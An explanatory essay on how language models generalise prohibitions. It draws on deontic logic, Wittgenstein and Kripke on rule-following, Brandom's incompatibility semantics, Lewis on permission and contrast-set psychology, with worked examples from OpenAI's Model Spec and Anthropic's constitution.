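# How language models generalise prohibitions: what "do not" leaves open and what fills the gap

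## What does a prohibition say, and what does it leave open?

A language model is a computer program that produces text, and the people who build and deploy one steer it partly with prohibitions. A prohibition is an instruction or trained rule about what the model should not do, and a requirement is one about what it should do. Developers rely on prohibitions most where the stakes are highest. In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's written account of how its models should behave, the rules that no customer can override are "mostly prohibitive". Askell and Carlsmith, in *Claude's Constitution*, the corresponding document at the AI company Anthropic, list seven "hard constraints" for its Claude models, all of them things Claude should never do. To study how models generalise prohibitions is to ask which behaviour replaces the forbidden one and how far the rule carries into situations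 its author never thought about.

A waiter is about to bring a customer exactly one food from a tray of soup, rice, salad, bread and chips. "Serve the soup" leaves the waiter one way to comply, while "Do not serve the chips" leaves four. If the tray held a hundred foods, the requirement would still leave one way to comply, but the prohibition would leave ninety-nine.

Let A be the set of available options and F the set of forbidden ones. The compliant alternatives are A − F, which is everything in A that is not also in F. Here A has five members, F has one, and A − F has four. If all five foods were equally likely beforehand, "serve the soup" gives the waiter log₂ 5, or about 2.3, bits of information, while "do not serve the chips" gives log₂ (5/4), or about 0.3 bits. With a hundred foods, the figures are 6.6 and 0.01 bits. Askell and Carlsmith similarly describe hard constraints as "filters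 on the space of acceptable actions".

The gap between the two instructions also depends on the customer getting exactly one food. If the waiter can bring any combination of the five foods, including none, there are 2⁵ = 32 options. "Serve the soup" then leaves the 16 that include soup, and "do not serve the chips" leaves the 16 that lack chips, so the two are equally informative. A requirement narrows behaviour only to the extent that meeting it rules out alternatives. Replies to a user are a mixed case, because an assistant can't both answer a question and decline to answer it, but it can give some facts and also suggest a doctor.

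Any number of prohibitions, unlike requirements, can be obeyed at once, provided that doing nothing is possible and no rule forbids it. The waiter can obey five separate bans on the five foods by bringing an empty tray, but can't obey both "bring only the soup" and "bring only the rice". Askell and Carlsmith make this point about the hard constraints, which Claude can always satisfy together by refusing, and OpenAI tells its models to default to inaction when two of its non-overridable principles conflict. This compatibility is probably part of why absolute rules are so often negative. However, the option that always complies is often the least useful one in A, and Askell and Carlsmith add that refusal may well conflict with the other things they want from the model.

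### Where the "not" goes

Small changes in wording can move the boundary of F or abolish it. The effect depends on the scope of the negation, meaning how much of the sentence the "not" covers. Deontic logic, the branch of logic that deals with obligation and permission, makes this scope explicit. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006), OB p means "it is obligatory that p" and ~ means "not". To forbid p is to assert OB ~p, "it is obligatory that not p". Moving the negation outside gives ~OB p, "it is not obligatory that p", which is a far weaker claim.

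Let p be "the waiter serves the chips". Then OB ~p is "do not serve the chips", and ~OB p is "you need not serve the chips", which takes nothing off the tray. A third sentence, "serve something other than the chips", sounds like the prohibition and is really a requirement with a loose object. The difference comes out if the waiter may bring one food or none:

| Instruction | Waiter brings chips | Waiter brings rice | Waiter brings nothing |
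|---|---|---|---|
| Do not serve the chips | breach | complies | complies |
| You need not serve the chips | complies | complies | complies |
| Serve something other than the chips | breach | complies | breach |
| Serve the soup | breach | breach | breach |

In the traditional scheme that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, everything is exactly one of obligatory, optional or forbidden. Something is optional if neither it nor its negation is obligatory. "Not obligatory" therefore covers both the optional and the forbidden. Taken strictly, "you need not serve the chips" doesn't confirm that chips are allowed, although almost any listener will take it to mean that they are.

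These slips matter in practice because developers write instructions in ordinary English. Someone who writes "you don't need to mention prices" and means "never mention prices" has left F empty. Someone who writes "do not recommend our competitors" and hopes the assistant will recommend the company's own products has written an instruction that the assistant can follow by recommending nothing. Leaving out a single word can be worse. OpenAI asks its models to watch for user mistakes such as a forgotten "not", and to check with the user before doing anything with serious consequences.

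A prohibition can also leave unclear whether it rules out an act or an outcome. "Never assist a bioweapons attack" restricts what the model does, whereas "see to it that no such attack happens" would give it a very open-ended goal. Askell and Carlsmith say explicitly that the hard constraints restrict actions rather than set goals. Because they want the constraints to be predictable, they accept the uncomfortable consequence that Claude should not undermine legitimate human oversight even to stop somebody else's attack.

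### Three questions about one instruction

The first thing a prohibition like "do not give medical advice" leaves open is what to do instead. Suppose a company gives this instruction to an assistant built on a language model, and a user writes that standing up too quickly makes them dizzy and they can't see. The assistant might refuse to discuss it, refer the user to a doctor, give general facts about dizziness, or change the subject. All of these comply with the instruction, at least on a natural reading, and the instruction does not rank them.

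OpenAI uses dizziness on standing as a worked example. Its model reply explains that this typically comes from a sudden drop in blood pressure, names common causes such as dehydration, and recommends a doctor if the symptoms are sudden, frequent or severe. The reply it marks as a violation is a flat diagnosis, "You have orthostatic hypotension." Both replies contain the same medical term, but they differ in how the assistant uses the information. OpenAI can make this distinction because its rule includes a positive instruction, which is to equip the user with information while stopping short of the definitive advice that a licensed professional should give.

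A neighbouring example about money shows what the positive half adds. A user asks whether to buy a certain stock, and the assistant replies that it isn't a licensed adviser, can't recommend specific investments, and that the answer depends on the user's goals and tolerance for risk. The reply gives no investment advice, but OpenAI still marks it as a violation, presumably because it leaves the user with almost nothing. Similarly, in an example about units, a developer has told the assistant to answer only in metric, never in imperial units, and a user asks for the distance to the sun in miles. The assistant could obey the ban by refusing outright or by giving the figure in kilometres without comment, but OpenAI rejects the refusal as unhelpful and the silent conversion as misleading. It prefers a reply that mentions the restriction and then gives the kilometres.

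Developers can close much of this gap by writing the replacement into the instruction. In another of OpenAI's examples, the developer tells an assistant acting as a maths tutor not to give the student the full solution, but to offer hints and guide the student one step at a time. Standing defaults close some of the gap too. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to be willing to tell users what it cannot help with, and to point them to emergency services when a life is at risk, whatever an operator (Anthropic's term for a business that builds on its models) has forbidden. Under those defaults, Claude should not respond to the dizzy user by quietly changing the subject, even though the operator's instruction permits it.

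A prohibition also leaves open which new cases fall within its extent, the set of all cases it covers. For example, it is unclear whether "do not give medical advice" applies to a question about how much water to drink on a hot day, a question about a sick dog, a novelist's request for a fictional doctor's diagnosis, or a traveller's request to translate the leaflet in a box of pills. Even OpenAI's approved reply about dizziness includes the remark that standing up slowly may prevent symptoms, which a strict reader of the bare instruction could count as advice. The company that wrote the instruction may have had no view on any of these cases, and two readings that agree on every case so far can differ on the next.

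How far a prohibition extends often depends on features that its wording doesn't mention. OpenAI wants its assistant to refuse to calculate the volume of a spherical bomb for a user who says they want to buy enough explosives to build it, but to do the same calculation for a user who only asks what the volume of such a sphere would be. The difference is the user's stated intention. Askell and Carlsmith discuss an operator who writes "Respond only in formal English and do not use casual language", after which a user writes in French. The operator may have wanted formality and not thought of French speakers, or may have specifically wanted English. If nothing else in the context settles it, they suggest that Claude might answer formally in both languages. This is sensible, but it works only because one reply can satisfy both readings. It wouldn't work for the novelist's character, because a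 reply can't both diagnose the character and decline to.

A prohibition can also leave open why the thing is forbidden. Askell and Carlsmith imagine an airline that instructs its customer-service assistant not to discuss current weather conditions, even if a customer asks. Out of context, this looks arbitrary, or even like withholding something important. They think a new employee would guess that the airline wants to avoid seeming to give authoritative predictions about delays, and would tell the customer that they can't discuss the topic. The guess makes the rule easier to accept, and it also gives the employee grounds to think that hinting at high winds is forbidden too, but that mentioning the destination's usual July climate is fine.

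The medical line works the same way, with identical wording serving different purposes. If the company worries about lawsuits, a refusal or a referral looks safest, and the rule probably covers a wide range of questions. If it worries that nobody can diagnose a patient through a chat window, the model can give general facts and a referral, and the novelist's question falls outside the rule. If the product is a recipe app and the company wants it to stay on topic, changing the subject is close to ideal, and a question about low-salt cooking is welcome. The reason can therefore largely answer the other two questions, but only if the model is given the reason or infers it correctly.

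### How a prohibition gets into a language model

A waiter has habits and some idea of what customers want, and these fill in whatever the instruction omits. The counterpart in a language model is a set of probabilities. The model receives text as a sequence of tokens, each of them a word or a piece of a word. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a whole reply is the product of these steps:

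P(reply | prompt) = P(t₁ | prompt) × P(t₂ | prompt, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | prompt, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

where t₁ to tₙ are the tokens of the reply and the bar means "given". For a language model, then, A is the set of all replies it could produce, and that set is enormous. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10²⁵⁰ different sequences of fifty tokens. Most are gibberish, but striking out every reply that amounts to a diagnosis would still leave far more than anyone could list. Counting options stops being informative at this point, and what matters is how the probability is spread over them.

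Suppose that, with no prohibition in place, the model would answer the dizzy user with a diagnosis 60% of the time, a referral 20%, general facts 15%, a refusal 4% and a change of subject 1%. If a prohibition only removed the diagnoses and kept the other replies in proportion, each remaining reply a would have the new probability P(a) / (1 − P(F)), where P(F) is the original probability of a forbidden reply. Here that means dividing by 0.4, so referrals would rise to 50%, general facts to 37.5%, refusals to 10% and changes of subject to 2.5%. The most likely replacement would be the permitted reply that was already most probable. Real prohibitions can also change the proportions among the permitted replies, and they usually make the forbidden reply less likely without making it impossible.

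Training sets the probabilities by adjusting the model's parameters, the many numbers that determine its output. In pretraining, the developer runs the model over a huge body of existing text and adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The pretrained model can continue almost any kind of text, but it answers questions only to the extent that answers tend to follow questions in the text it learned from. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. For example, OpenAI fine-tunes its models on conversations in which the model supplies only the assistant's part. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own replies, people or another program score them, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring replies more likely.

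A developer can teach a prohibition through fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. A fine-tuning example might show an assistant responding to a request for a diagnosis with general facts and a referral. This teaches the model one compliant alternative along with the ban, even if the developer didn't intend it to. In reinforcement learning, a low score for a diagnosis makes that reply less likely without showing the model what to say instead. Because the probabilities of all replies must add up to one, other replies become more likely. Which ones depends on what the model was already likely to produce and on how the other replies are scored.

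This is the difference between a prompted prohibition, which is in the text the model reads when someone uses it, and a trained prohibition, which is in the model's parameters. The company's line about medical advice is prompted, so the company can change it in a minute. It can fail because the model misreads it, gives it too little weight, or follows a conflicting instruction, such as one from an insistent user. A trained prohibition needs no wording in the prompt, so nobody can remove it by editing the prompt. It can fail because the training examples were too few or too alike, or because the scoring penalised one phrasing of the forbidden thing and missed the others. Rewriting a sentence may fix a prompted failure, but it is much less likely to fix a trained one, where the fault may lie in thousands of examples.

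Many of the most important prohibitions exist both as written rules and as patterns in a model's parameters, because OpenAI trains its models on the principles in the Model Spec and Anthropic uses its constitution in training. OpenAI describes the Model Spec as a relatively small set of rules that nobody can override and a larger set of defaults that developers and users can change through prompts. The written rules also keep changing, and OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list another revision of the Model Spec in August 2026. A revision takes effect in a model only after training has caught up, and OpenAI concedes that its production models do not yet fully reflect the text.

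## Can a rule say what to do by saying what it excludes?

Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks on rules cast doubt on whether a developer can settle what a prohibition covers by wording it more carefully or training on more examples, because any finite set of examples fits many rules that differ on the next case. A further argument, which draws on the American philosopher Robert Brandom, concerns what to do instead of the forbidden act. It applies even when everyone agrees exactly which acts are forbidden. Brandom explains what a claim means partly through what the claim rules out.

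### The pupil who goes on differently

Wittgenstein, in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), imagines a teacher training a pupil to write number series. The pupil responds to the order "+2" by adding two each time, and passes every test up to 1000. When the teacher asks him to continue, he writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012. The teacher protests, and the pupil answers that he went on in the same way. Repeating the old examples doesn't help, because they fit the pupil's rule as well as the teacher's. Perhaps he naturally understands the order as other people would understand "add 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000, 6 up to 3000".

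The teacher can insist that he meant 1002 to come after 1000, but he probably wasn't thinking of that step when he gave the order, and he certainly wasn't thinking of every later one. If he says he meant "write the next number but one", the pupil can misunderstand that formula too. Wittgenstein's paradox is that no rule could determine what to do, because "every course of action can be made out to accord with the rule".

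Saul Kripke turned these remarks into a sceptical argument in a 1982 book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) calls it the most widely discussed commentary on the subject. Verheggen sets out Kripke's main example in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*. Someone who has only ever added numbers below 57 works out 68 + 57 and gets 125. A sceptic asks how she knows that by "plus" she used to mean addition and not "quus", a function that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. If she meant quus, the right answer is 5. All her earlier sums fit both functions, and Kripke's sceptic concludes that no fact about her determines which one she meant.

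Scholars dispute whether Wittgenstein would have accepted this. Wright (1984) doubts that Kripke reads him correctly, and Wittgenstein himself calls the paradox a misunderstanding later in the passage that states it. He thinks people do grasp rules in a way that isn't interpretation, and that this grasp shows in what they count as obeying and disobeying. The underdetermination in the examples is real on either reading.

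The puzzle carries over to prohibitions easily. Suppose a developer penalises a model in a thousand training conversations in which it told a user what illness the user had. All the users asked about themselves, and all of them wrote fewer than 500 words. At least three rules forbid every one of those replies:

| Rule | The thousand training cases | Short question about a sick dog | 600 words about the user's own symptoms |
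|---|---|---|---|
| Never diagnose any patient | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |
| Never diagnose a human patient | forbidden | permitted | forbidden |
| Never diagnose in reply to fewer than 500 words | forbidden | forbidden | permitted |

The rule about message length is as contrived as quus, but the rule about human patients is sensible and may be what the developer wanted. More examples help with the case they cover. A few conversations about dogs would show whether the rule applies to any patient or only to human patients, but not whether it applies to the novelist's fictional patient.

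Prohibitions also have a difficulty that "+2" doesn't. The teacher's rule and the pupil's rule each give exactly one next number, so knowing which rule is in force settles the answer. Knowing which rule about diagnosis is in force still doesn't determine what the model should write. Two of Wittgenstein's formulas show the difference, though he wasn't discussing prohibitions. People use y = x² as a formula that determines y for a given x, and y ≠ x² as one that doesn't. For x = 3, the equation gives 9, while the inequality allows any number except 9.

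### Rules that need rules, and regularities that fit too many

Brandom's *Making It Explicit* (1994) uses Wittgenstein's objections to two accounts of what it is to act correctly. On the first, which Brandom calls regulism, to act correctly is to follow an explicit rule. But people can apply a rule correctly or incorrectly, so the account needs a second rule for applying the first, a third for applying the second, and so on without end. On the second, which he calls regularism, a rule is just a regularity in what people do. But any finite stretch of behaviour fits many regularities, including contrived ones that philosophers call "gerrymandered". Whatever somebody does next continues at least one of them, so nothing counts as a mistake.

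Developers face both problems. A prohibition written in a prompt is an explicit rule. If the developer adds "medical advice means telling users what condition they have", someone must then decide whether "you could read up on orthostatic hypotension" tells the user what condition they have. A trained prohibition starts as a set of scored examples, and many patterns fit those examples, as in the table.

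In practice, people do stop clarifying. Wittgenstein compares a rule to a signpost, which people follow because they have learned to react to it in a certain way and because there is a custom of using signposts. When he runs out of justifications, he says, "This is simply what I do." What a prohibition requires therefore depends partly on the habits of whoever receives it, and a language model's habits may not match those of the people who wrote the rule.

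### Defining "not" by what it excludes

Brandom's positive proposal starts from incompatibility, the relation between two claims that cannot both hold. Nothing can be red all over and green all over at once because of what the words mean, although the two sentences don't contradict each other in their logical form. According to *Negation, material incompatibilities and inferential thickness*, this colour case had forced Wittgenstein to admit by 1929 that such exclusions don't reduce to formal contradictions, and he then examined a kind of negation that leaves many alternatives open, sometimes infinitely many.

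In lectures in 2006, Brandom built a formal theory of meaning on this relation, and Fermüller, in *Some Critical Remarks on Incompatibility Semantics*, gives its axioms. The theory begins with a division of all sets of claims into coherent and incoherent ones. Adding claims to an incoherent set never makes it coherent, and two claims are incompatible when the set containing both is incoherent. Let I(p) stand for everything incompatible with p. Then entailment is defined by

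p entails q if and only if I(q) ⊆ I(p)

In words, p entails q when everything that excludes q also excludes p. "The dish is tomato soup" entails "the dish is soup", because anything that rules out soup rules out tomato soup. For negation, the axiom is that

X is incompatible with not-p if and only if X entails p

This makes not-p the weakest claim incompatible with p, in the sense that every other claim incompatible with p entails it. By the axiom, p is incompatible with not-p because p entails itself. Now suppose q is any claim incompatible with p, and X is any claim incompatible with not-p. By the axiom, X entails p, so everything incompatible with p, including q, is also incompatible with X. Everything incompatible with not-p is therefore incompatible with q, which is what it means for q to entail not-p.

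If the waiter brings a single food, "the dish is rice" and "the dish is salad" both entail "the dish is not chips". Both are more specific than the negation, which only rules out chips.

### The incompatibility critique

These definitions yield an argument about prohibitions that we can call the incompatibility critique. The argument has no standard statement, so this version is a reconstruction. It takes its account of entailment and negation from Brandom, and the contrast between formulas that do and don't determine a value from Wittgenstein. Its last step needs a principle about explanation that neither of them supplies.

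Let p be "the assistant diagnoses the user". Consider three mutually exclusive replies: the assistant only refuses, only refers the user to a doctor, or only gives general facts. Each is incompatible with p, so by the proof above each entails not-p.

Not-p does not entail any of them, as long as each has at least one possible rival. Suppose not-p entailed "only refuses". Then everything that excludes "only refuses" would exclude not-p. "Only refers" excludes "only refuses", so it would exclude not-p and, by the axiom for negation, entail p. An assistant that only referred the user to a doctor would thereby be diagnosing. But "only refers" also excludes p. It would entail something it excludes, which would make it incoherent, and no assistant could do it. Assistants can refer people to doctors, so not-p does not entail "only refuses". The same reasoning works for each of the other replies.

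Not-p does entail the whole list joined by "or". *Revisiting Brandom's Incompatibility Semantics* (Fermüller and Hafner, 2022) explains that, in this theory, entailing a set of claims means entailing that at least one of them holds. If the only possibilities are diagnosing, refusing, referring and giving facts, the prohibition on diagnosing entails that the assistant will refuse, refer or give facts.

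Suppose the assistant refers the user to a doctor, and someone asks why it did that instead of refusing. The prohibition can't explain this choice by itself, because both responses comply with it. It explains why the assistant didn't give a diagnosis, and it can be part of a longer explanation of the referral, but that explanation must also include something that favours referring over refusing.

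The derivation still works in a weaker logic than Brandom's, with a small change. Kürbis (2019), in *An Argument for Minimal Logic*, also treats not-p as the minimal claim incompatible with p, but argues that this supports a logic in which double negations don't cancel. In that logic, "only refers" would entail both that the assistant refrains from diagnosing and that it doesn't refrain, which is still incoherent.

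A better objection is that the argument applies to requirements too. "Refer the user to a doctor" entails neither "refer the user only to a family doctor" nor "refer the user only to a hospital". David Lewis, in *A problem about permission* (1975), remarks that even a man who must spend the whole day at prayer can choose where in his prayers to take a breath. Every instruction short of a complete script leaves incompatible ways of complying. This seems correct, so the critique doesn't expose a special defect in the word "not". Instructions differ in how much the options they leave open vary in ways the author cares about. A company may not mind which doctor its assistant suggests, but it probably minds a great deal whether a frightened user gets facts or a flat refusal.

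Fermüller's complaint about Brandom bears on the extent of a prohibition. Brandom claimed that one could compute the incompatibilities of complex sentences from those of simpler ones. Fermüller shows that this fails for negation. In his counterexample, a and b are both possible, and a entails b but b doesn't entail a. Facts about which of a and b exclude each other can't produce that pattern unless the language also contains "not a" and "not b". The two plain sentences allow 5 possible frames, or patterns of incompatibility, and adding their negations allows more than twice as many.

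A developer might know that a reply can name a medical condition, that a reply can give medical advice, and that the same reply can do both. Naming a condition might still always count as advice, or only sometimes. Training examples that contain both a named condition and advice don't settle which is true, however many there are. An example of a reply that names a condition without giving advice does, and OpenAI's approved reply about dizziness is one.

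### Could something else settle it?

The most direct reply to Kripke's sceptic is that the adder meant plus because she was disposed to answer 125, meaning she would have given that answer if asked. This reply looks promising for a language model, because a developer can run the model on the dizzy user's message a thousand times and count the referrals. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* lists three objections that Kripke considers. Dispositions are finite, whereas addition covers numbers too long for anyone to read. People also make systematic errors. Someone who regularly forgets to carry a digit is disposed to give certain wrong answers, which the dispositional account seems to count as right answers for some other function. Finally, a disposition is a fact about what someone will do, but meaning plus concerns what she ought to answer.

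The objection about errors applies best to language models. Suppose a model diagnoses only users who write in capital letters. One developer might say it sometimes breaks the prohibition on diagnosing, and another that it has perfectly learned a prohibition with an exception for capitals. Both descriptions fit the same counts, so the counts can't show which is right. Diagnosing those users is an error only by a standard outside the model, such as what its developer wanted.

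Dispositions do answer the incompatibility critique fairly well, though. The model's existing probabilities explain why it refers the user elsewhere instead of refusing. They do so by supplying something the prohibition lacks, which is necessary according to the critique.

Wittgenstein emphasises shared practice. He denies that just one person could have followed a rule just once, because following rules is a custom, like playing chess. Kripke develops this in his "sceptical solution". He stops looking for a private fact about what a person means by "plus", and argues that other people are entitled to say she means addition roughly when her answers agree with theirs. Similarly, a new receptionist at a clinic might be told by her manager only "don't give medical advice". She hears her colleagues put callers through to a nurse and does the same, and they correct her when she slips.

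The receptionist's case also shows how little of this comes from the prohibition. Her colleagues taught her to transfer the call by doing it in front of her. If they had merely frowned whenever she gave advice, she would have learned only what not to do, and could have settled on hanging up. A language model's training text contains plenty of recorded human practice, and developers add their own corrections, so the model has some customs to draw on. But Wittgenstein asks who is right if two people react differently to the same order and the same training. He suggests that we interpret an unknown language by reference to the common behaviour of mankind, and how far a model shares that behaviour is an empirical question.

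Brandom likewise grounds rules in practice. People treat one another's acts as correct or incorrect before anyone states a rule, and he doesn't try to reduce this practice to regularities. But people may be wrong about what they treat as correct. If so, something must make their verdicts right or wrong, and we might again have to choose between further rules and further regularities.

Another reply is that some categories are more natural than others. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), Lewis argued that, other things being equal, we should interpret people's words and thoughts as picking out the more natural candidates, such as plus over quus. A model trained on human writing presumably learns "diagnosis" more easily than "diagnosis in reply to fewer than 500 words", which would rule out the least plausible row of the table. Naturalness does less to decide between "any patient"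 and "a human patient", since both are fairly natural categories. It also doesn't settle what the model should do instead. Even if "diagnosis" is a natural class of replies, everything else (refusals, recipes, bus timetables) is not, and the model still has to choose a reply from it.

### Leaving the choice open on purpose

Prohibitions may be meant to leave options open, though the discussion so far treats that openness as a problem. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick argued that rights are side constraints, which limit what people may do in pursuit of their goals, whatever those are, without adding a further goal of minimising violations. A constraint against theft isn't meant to tell people what to do with their time, and it would be much more intrusive if it did.

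Askell and Carlsmith want much the same from the hard constraints. They rely mainly on Claude's judgment and character for good behaviour, generally preferring these to strict rules, and call the constraints a backstop in case other efforts fail. They deliberately limit the constraints to flagrant cases, where Claude would knowingly be doing the forbidden thing or thinks it quite likely, leaving unclear cases to ordinary judgment. This is a sensible way to manage the pupil's problem. Two readings of "never help build a mass-casualty weapon" may differ over a strange borderline case, but the difference matters less if the rule doesn't govern such cases, although someone still has to recognise which cases are flagrant.

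This is the strongest reply, and anyone who makes it accepts the critique's conclusion. A side constraint works well for an agent who already has decent aims, because those aims determine which of the permitted actions the agent takes. Nozick could assume that people already have aims of their own. Whoever trains a language model has to instil them, and a developer who adds a prohibition to a model with poor habits is left with whichever of those habits the prohibition permits.

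### Shrinking and enlarging what is allowed

Lewis's paper gives a precise picture of what commands do. He describes a game in which one player, the Master, controls another, the Slave, entirely by commanding and permitting. At each moment there is a "sphere of permissibility", a set P of possible courses of events, and the Slave tries to make sure that what actually happens is in P. When the Master commands that φ, the new sphere is

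P ∩ φ

where φ stands for the set of possibilities in which the command is fulfilled. To remove any more would be gratuitous, Lewis argues, since the Master commanded φ and nothing further, and to add anything would be gratuitous because he hasn't permitted anything. A prohibition on φ is a command that not-φ, so it removes the φ-possibilities and leaves the rest. Provided that φ has a definite extent, there is no mystery about what a prohibition takes away. All the uncertainty is about which of the remaining possibilities the Slave will choose.

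The same notation shows why the waiter could obey all five bans with an empty tray. After bans on F₁, F₂, …, Fₙ, the sphere is P − (F₁ ∪ F₂ ∪ … ∪ Fₙ). If doing nothing was in P and belongs to none of the forbidden sets, it remains in the sphere however many bans there are. Claude can likewise satisfy all its hard constraints by refusing, but only because every constraint on the current list is a "never". Askell and Carlsmith's general definition also allows for things that Claude should "always" do. If the list included an "always", refusing could violate it, and two such constraints could conflict.

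A rule worded as a prohibition can still require action. "Do not leave a customer's question unanswered" forbids doing nothing, so it can conflict with other prohibitions. Suppose an airline gives its assistant this instruction along with "do not discuss the weather", and a customer asks only whether it is snowing in Oslo. The assistant can follow both instructions only if the airline accepts "I can't discuss the weather" as an answer.

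Prohibitions that are compatible at the start of a task can also become incompatible partway through. An assistant that handles payments might be banned from moving money without approval and from leaving the accounts unbalanced. Before it begins, it can satisfy both bans by doing nothing. Suppose it gets approval and takes the money out of one account, but learns before the money reaches the other account that the customer has withdrawn approval. Stopping would leave the accounts unbalanced. Finishing the transfer would move money without approval, and so would putting the money back, unless the approval rule has an exception for undoing a transfer. In Lewis's terms, fewer possibilities remain accessible as time passes, and the ones that complied with both bans may be among those lost.

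Lewis discusses a simpler way for commands to leave the Slave with no options. At dawn the Master commands the Slave to carry rocks all day, and at noon he decides he would prefer a lighter task and commands that instead. The intersection of the two commands contains nothing the Slave can still do. Lewis blames the Master, who should have permitted the lighter task before commanding it, and doesn't think the rule for commands needs changing.

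Permission is much harder to describe. Lewis shows that it is unrealistic to treat it by analogy with commands and say that permitting φ enlarges the sphere to P ∪ φ, so that every way of doing φ becomes allowed. Suppose the Slave must carry rocks every day and must never touch the Master's wine, and on Thursday the Master tells him that he may do no work tomorrow. The Master has permitted a holiday on Friday, but presumably not one that runs on through Saturday or one spent in the wine cellar, although both are ways of doing no work on Friday. The new sphere is P together with some part of φ that the Master hasn't specified.

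Lewis tries several principles for picking which possibilities become permissible, and none of them satisfies him. Adding as few as possible would leave the Slave only one exact way to spend his holiday. Adding those most like the ones already allowed suggests a Friday spent lifting weights in the gymnasium, because that is most like carrying rocks. Adding those that were closest to being permissible before may be right, but it leaves unexplained what made them closer. In *Scorekeeping in a Language Game* (1979), Lewis noted that the Master could even make statements about which options are more nearly permissible. He still thought that requiring the Master's statements to come out true does not determine exactly what changes.

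Lewis also considers whether the Slave could use the Master's purposes to work out what a permission has added. If the Slave knows those purposes fully, he can ignore the commands and do whatever serves the purposes. If he doesn't know them, he can't work out what has been added. The appeal to purposes therefore works only if he knows enough but not too much, and Lewis finds it hard to believe that the game depends on such a delicate balance. But that balance seems ordinary for an employee or an assistant, who can understand roughly what a pharmacy is trying to do and still need to be told that its lawyers object to a particular kind of answer.

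The suggestion most relevant to prompts is to write the sphere as a list of rules and strike out whichever rule conflicts with the permission. Lewis objects that the result depends on how the list is written. Suppose a pharmacy wants its assistant never to diagnose adults or children or recommend drugs to them. One employee writes the rules by activity, as "do not diagnose anyone" and "do not recommend drugs to anyone". Another writes them by customer, as "do not diagnose adults or recommend drugs to them" and "do not diagnose children or recommend drugs to them". The two prompts forbid the same replies. The pharmacy then adds "you may recommend a painkiller to an adult with a headache". Striking out the conflicting rule lets the assistant recommend drugs to children under the first prompt and diagnose adults under the second.

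No sensible reader would draw either conclusion, but it is hard to say what principle that reader is using. In *A Problem about Permission and Possibility*, Yablo returns to the problem and expects any theory to explain what else a permission permits. Lewis doubted that there is always an answer. He borrows a case in which someone, such as a parent, rules that a child may play only after doing homework and may watch television only if the child plays. The parent then permits the child to watch television without doing the homework. Lewis finds it unclear whether the child may now watch television without playing, and he thinks it might stay unclear even to someone who knew everything relevant about the people and their reasons. A developer who writes an exception into a prohibition can avoid some of this uncertainty by saying what remains forbidden, for instance that the assistant may suggest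 a painkiller to an adult with a headache but must still not diagnose the cause.

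## How do people and language models interpret "not"?

People unconsciously fill in much of what a negation leaves open. If a customer says "not the chips", the waiter thinks of rice or salad and probably never considers bringing nothing. Psychologists use the term "contrast set" for the alternatives a listener has in mind on hearing "not X". For "not red", the contrast set is usually the other colours.

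Oaksford and Stenning (1992), in *Reasoning with conditionals containing negated constituents*, used contrast sets, the sets of alternatives to a negated item, to explain how people reason with negative sentences. One of their examples is "Johnny didn't travel to Manchester by train". Stressing "train" implies that Johnny got to Manchester some other way, stressing "Manchester" suggests that he went somewhere else, and stressing "Johnny" suggests that someone else made the trip. The listener's knowledge of travel narrows each set. The alternatives to a train are other means of transport, and if Johnny set off from London, they probably don't include a ship. Oaksford and Stenning conclude that the best alternatives closely resemble the negated item in the relevant respects.

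Stressing a different word can also change what a prohibition seems to leave open. "Don't give MEDICAL advice" suggests that other kinds of advice are fine, while "don't give medical ADVICE" suggests that medical information is fine. Written prompts usually don't mark stress, so a model can only use context to infer which reading is intended.

When the contrast set is unclear, people can simply choose the items a rule mentions, an error psychologists call matching bias. Suppose people must choose which cards to turn over to check the rule "if a card does not have an A on one side, it has a 2 on the other". Only cards showing a letter other than A or a number other than 2 could break the rule, but many people turn over the A and the 2. In one of their three experiments, Oaksford and Stenning made the contrast set easier to construct, and choices that would confirm or falsify the rule then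 outnumbered matching. They concluded that people match only when they have too little information, or ambiguous information, to interpret the negation as intended. Oaksford (2002) defended this account against the view that people simply match in *Contrast classes and matching bias as explanations of the effects of negation*, but acknowledged one major anomaly.

### How context shrinks "not X"

A contrast set has likely and unlikely members, and experience teaches people which are which. Vance and Oaksford (2021), in *Explaining the Implicit Negations Effect in Conditional Inference*, give Johnny some travelling habits, with these probabilities for his next journey:

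| Destination | By train | By ferry or plane | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manchester | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Paris | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| Dublin | 0.00 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Someone who knows these habits and hears "Johnny did not go to Manchester" should give Dublin a probability of 0.44/0.60, or 73%. If the listener also knows that Johnny took the train, only Paris is left. If the listener instead knows that he didn't take the train, the probability of Dublin rises to 0.44/0.50, or 88%. The listener's other knowledge changes which alternative the same denial suggests.

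Vance and Oaksford wanted to explain why people reason differently from "not X" than from a statement that names an alternative to X. In an earlier experiment that they cite, participants learned the rule "if not A, then not 2". They accepted the conclusion "not A" 61% of the time after reading "not 2", but only 11% of the time after reading "7", although 7 is not 2 either. Johnny's habits show how such a difference could be reasonable. Someone who hears that he didn't go to Manchester should be 83% confident that he didn't take the train, but only 37.5% confident on hearing that he went to Paris. In three experiments, Vance and Oaksford taught participants probabilities of this kind in a short learning phase, and they could make the effect appear or disappear by changing the probabilities. This supports the view that people learn contrast sets from examples.

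Kruszewski, Paperno and colleagues (2017) studied contrast sets for ordinary nouns on a larger scale in *There Is No Logical Negation Here, But There Are Alternatives*. "This is not a dog, it is a wolf" sounds natural and "this is not a dog, it is a screwdriver" doesn't, although logically a wolf and a screwdriver are equally good examples of things that aren't dogs. The researchers paired 50 nouns with a range of possible alternatives and asked at least ten people per pair to rate the plausibility of such sentences from 1 to 5. Unrelated alternatives got a median rating of 1.2. Alternatives that tend to occur in the same contexts as the original noun in a large body of text, as "iguana" does with "lizard", got 4.1.

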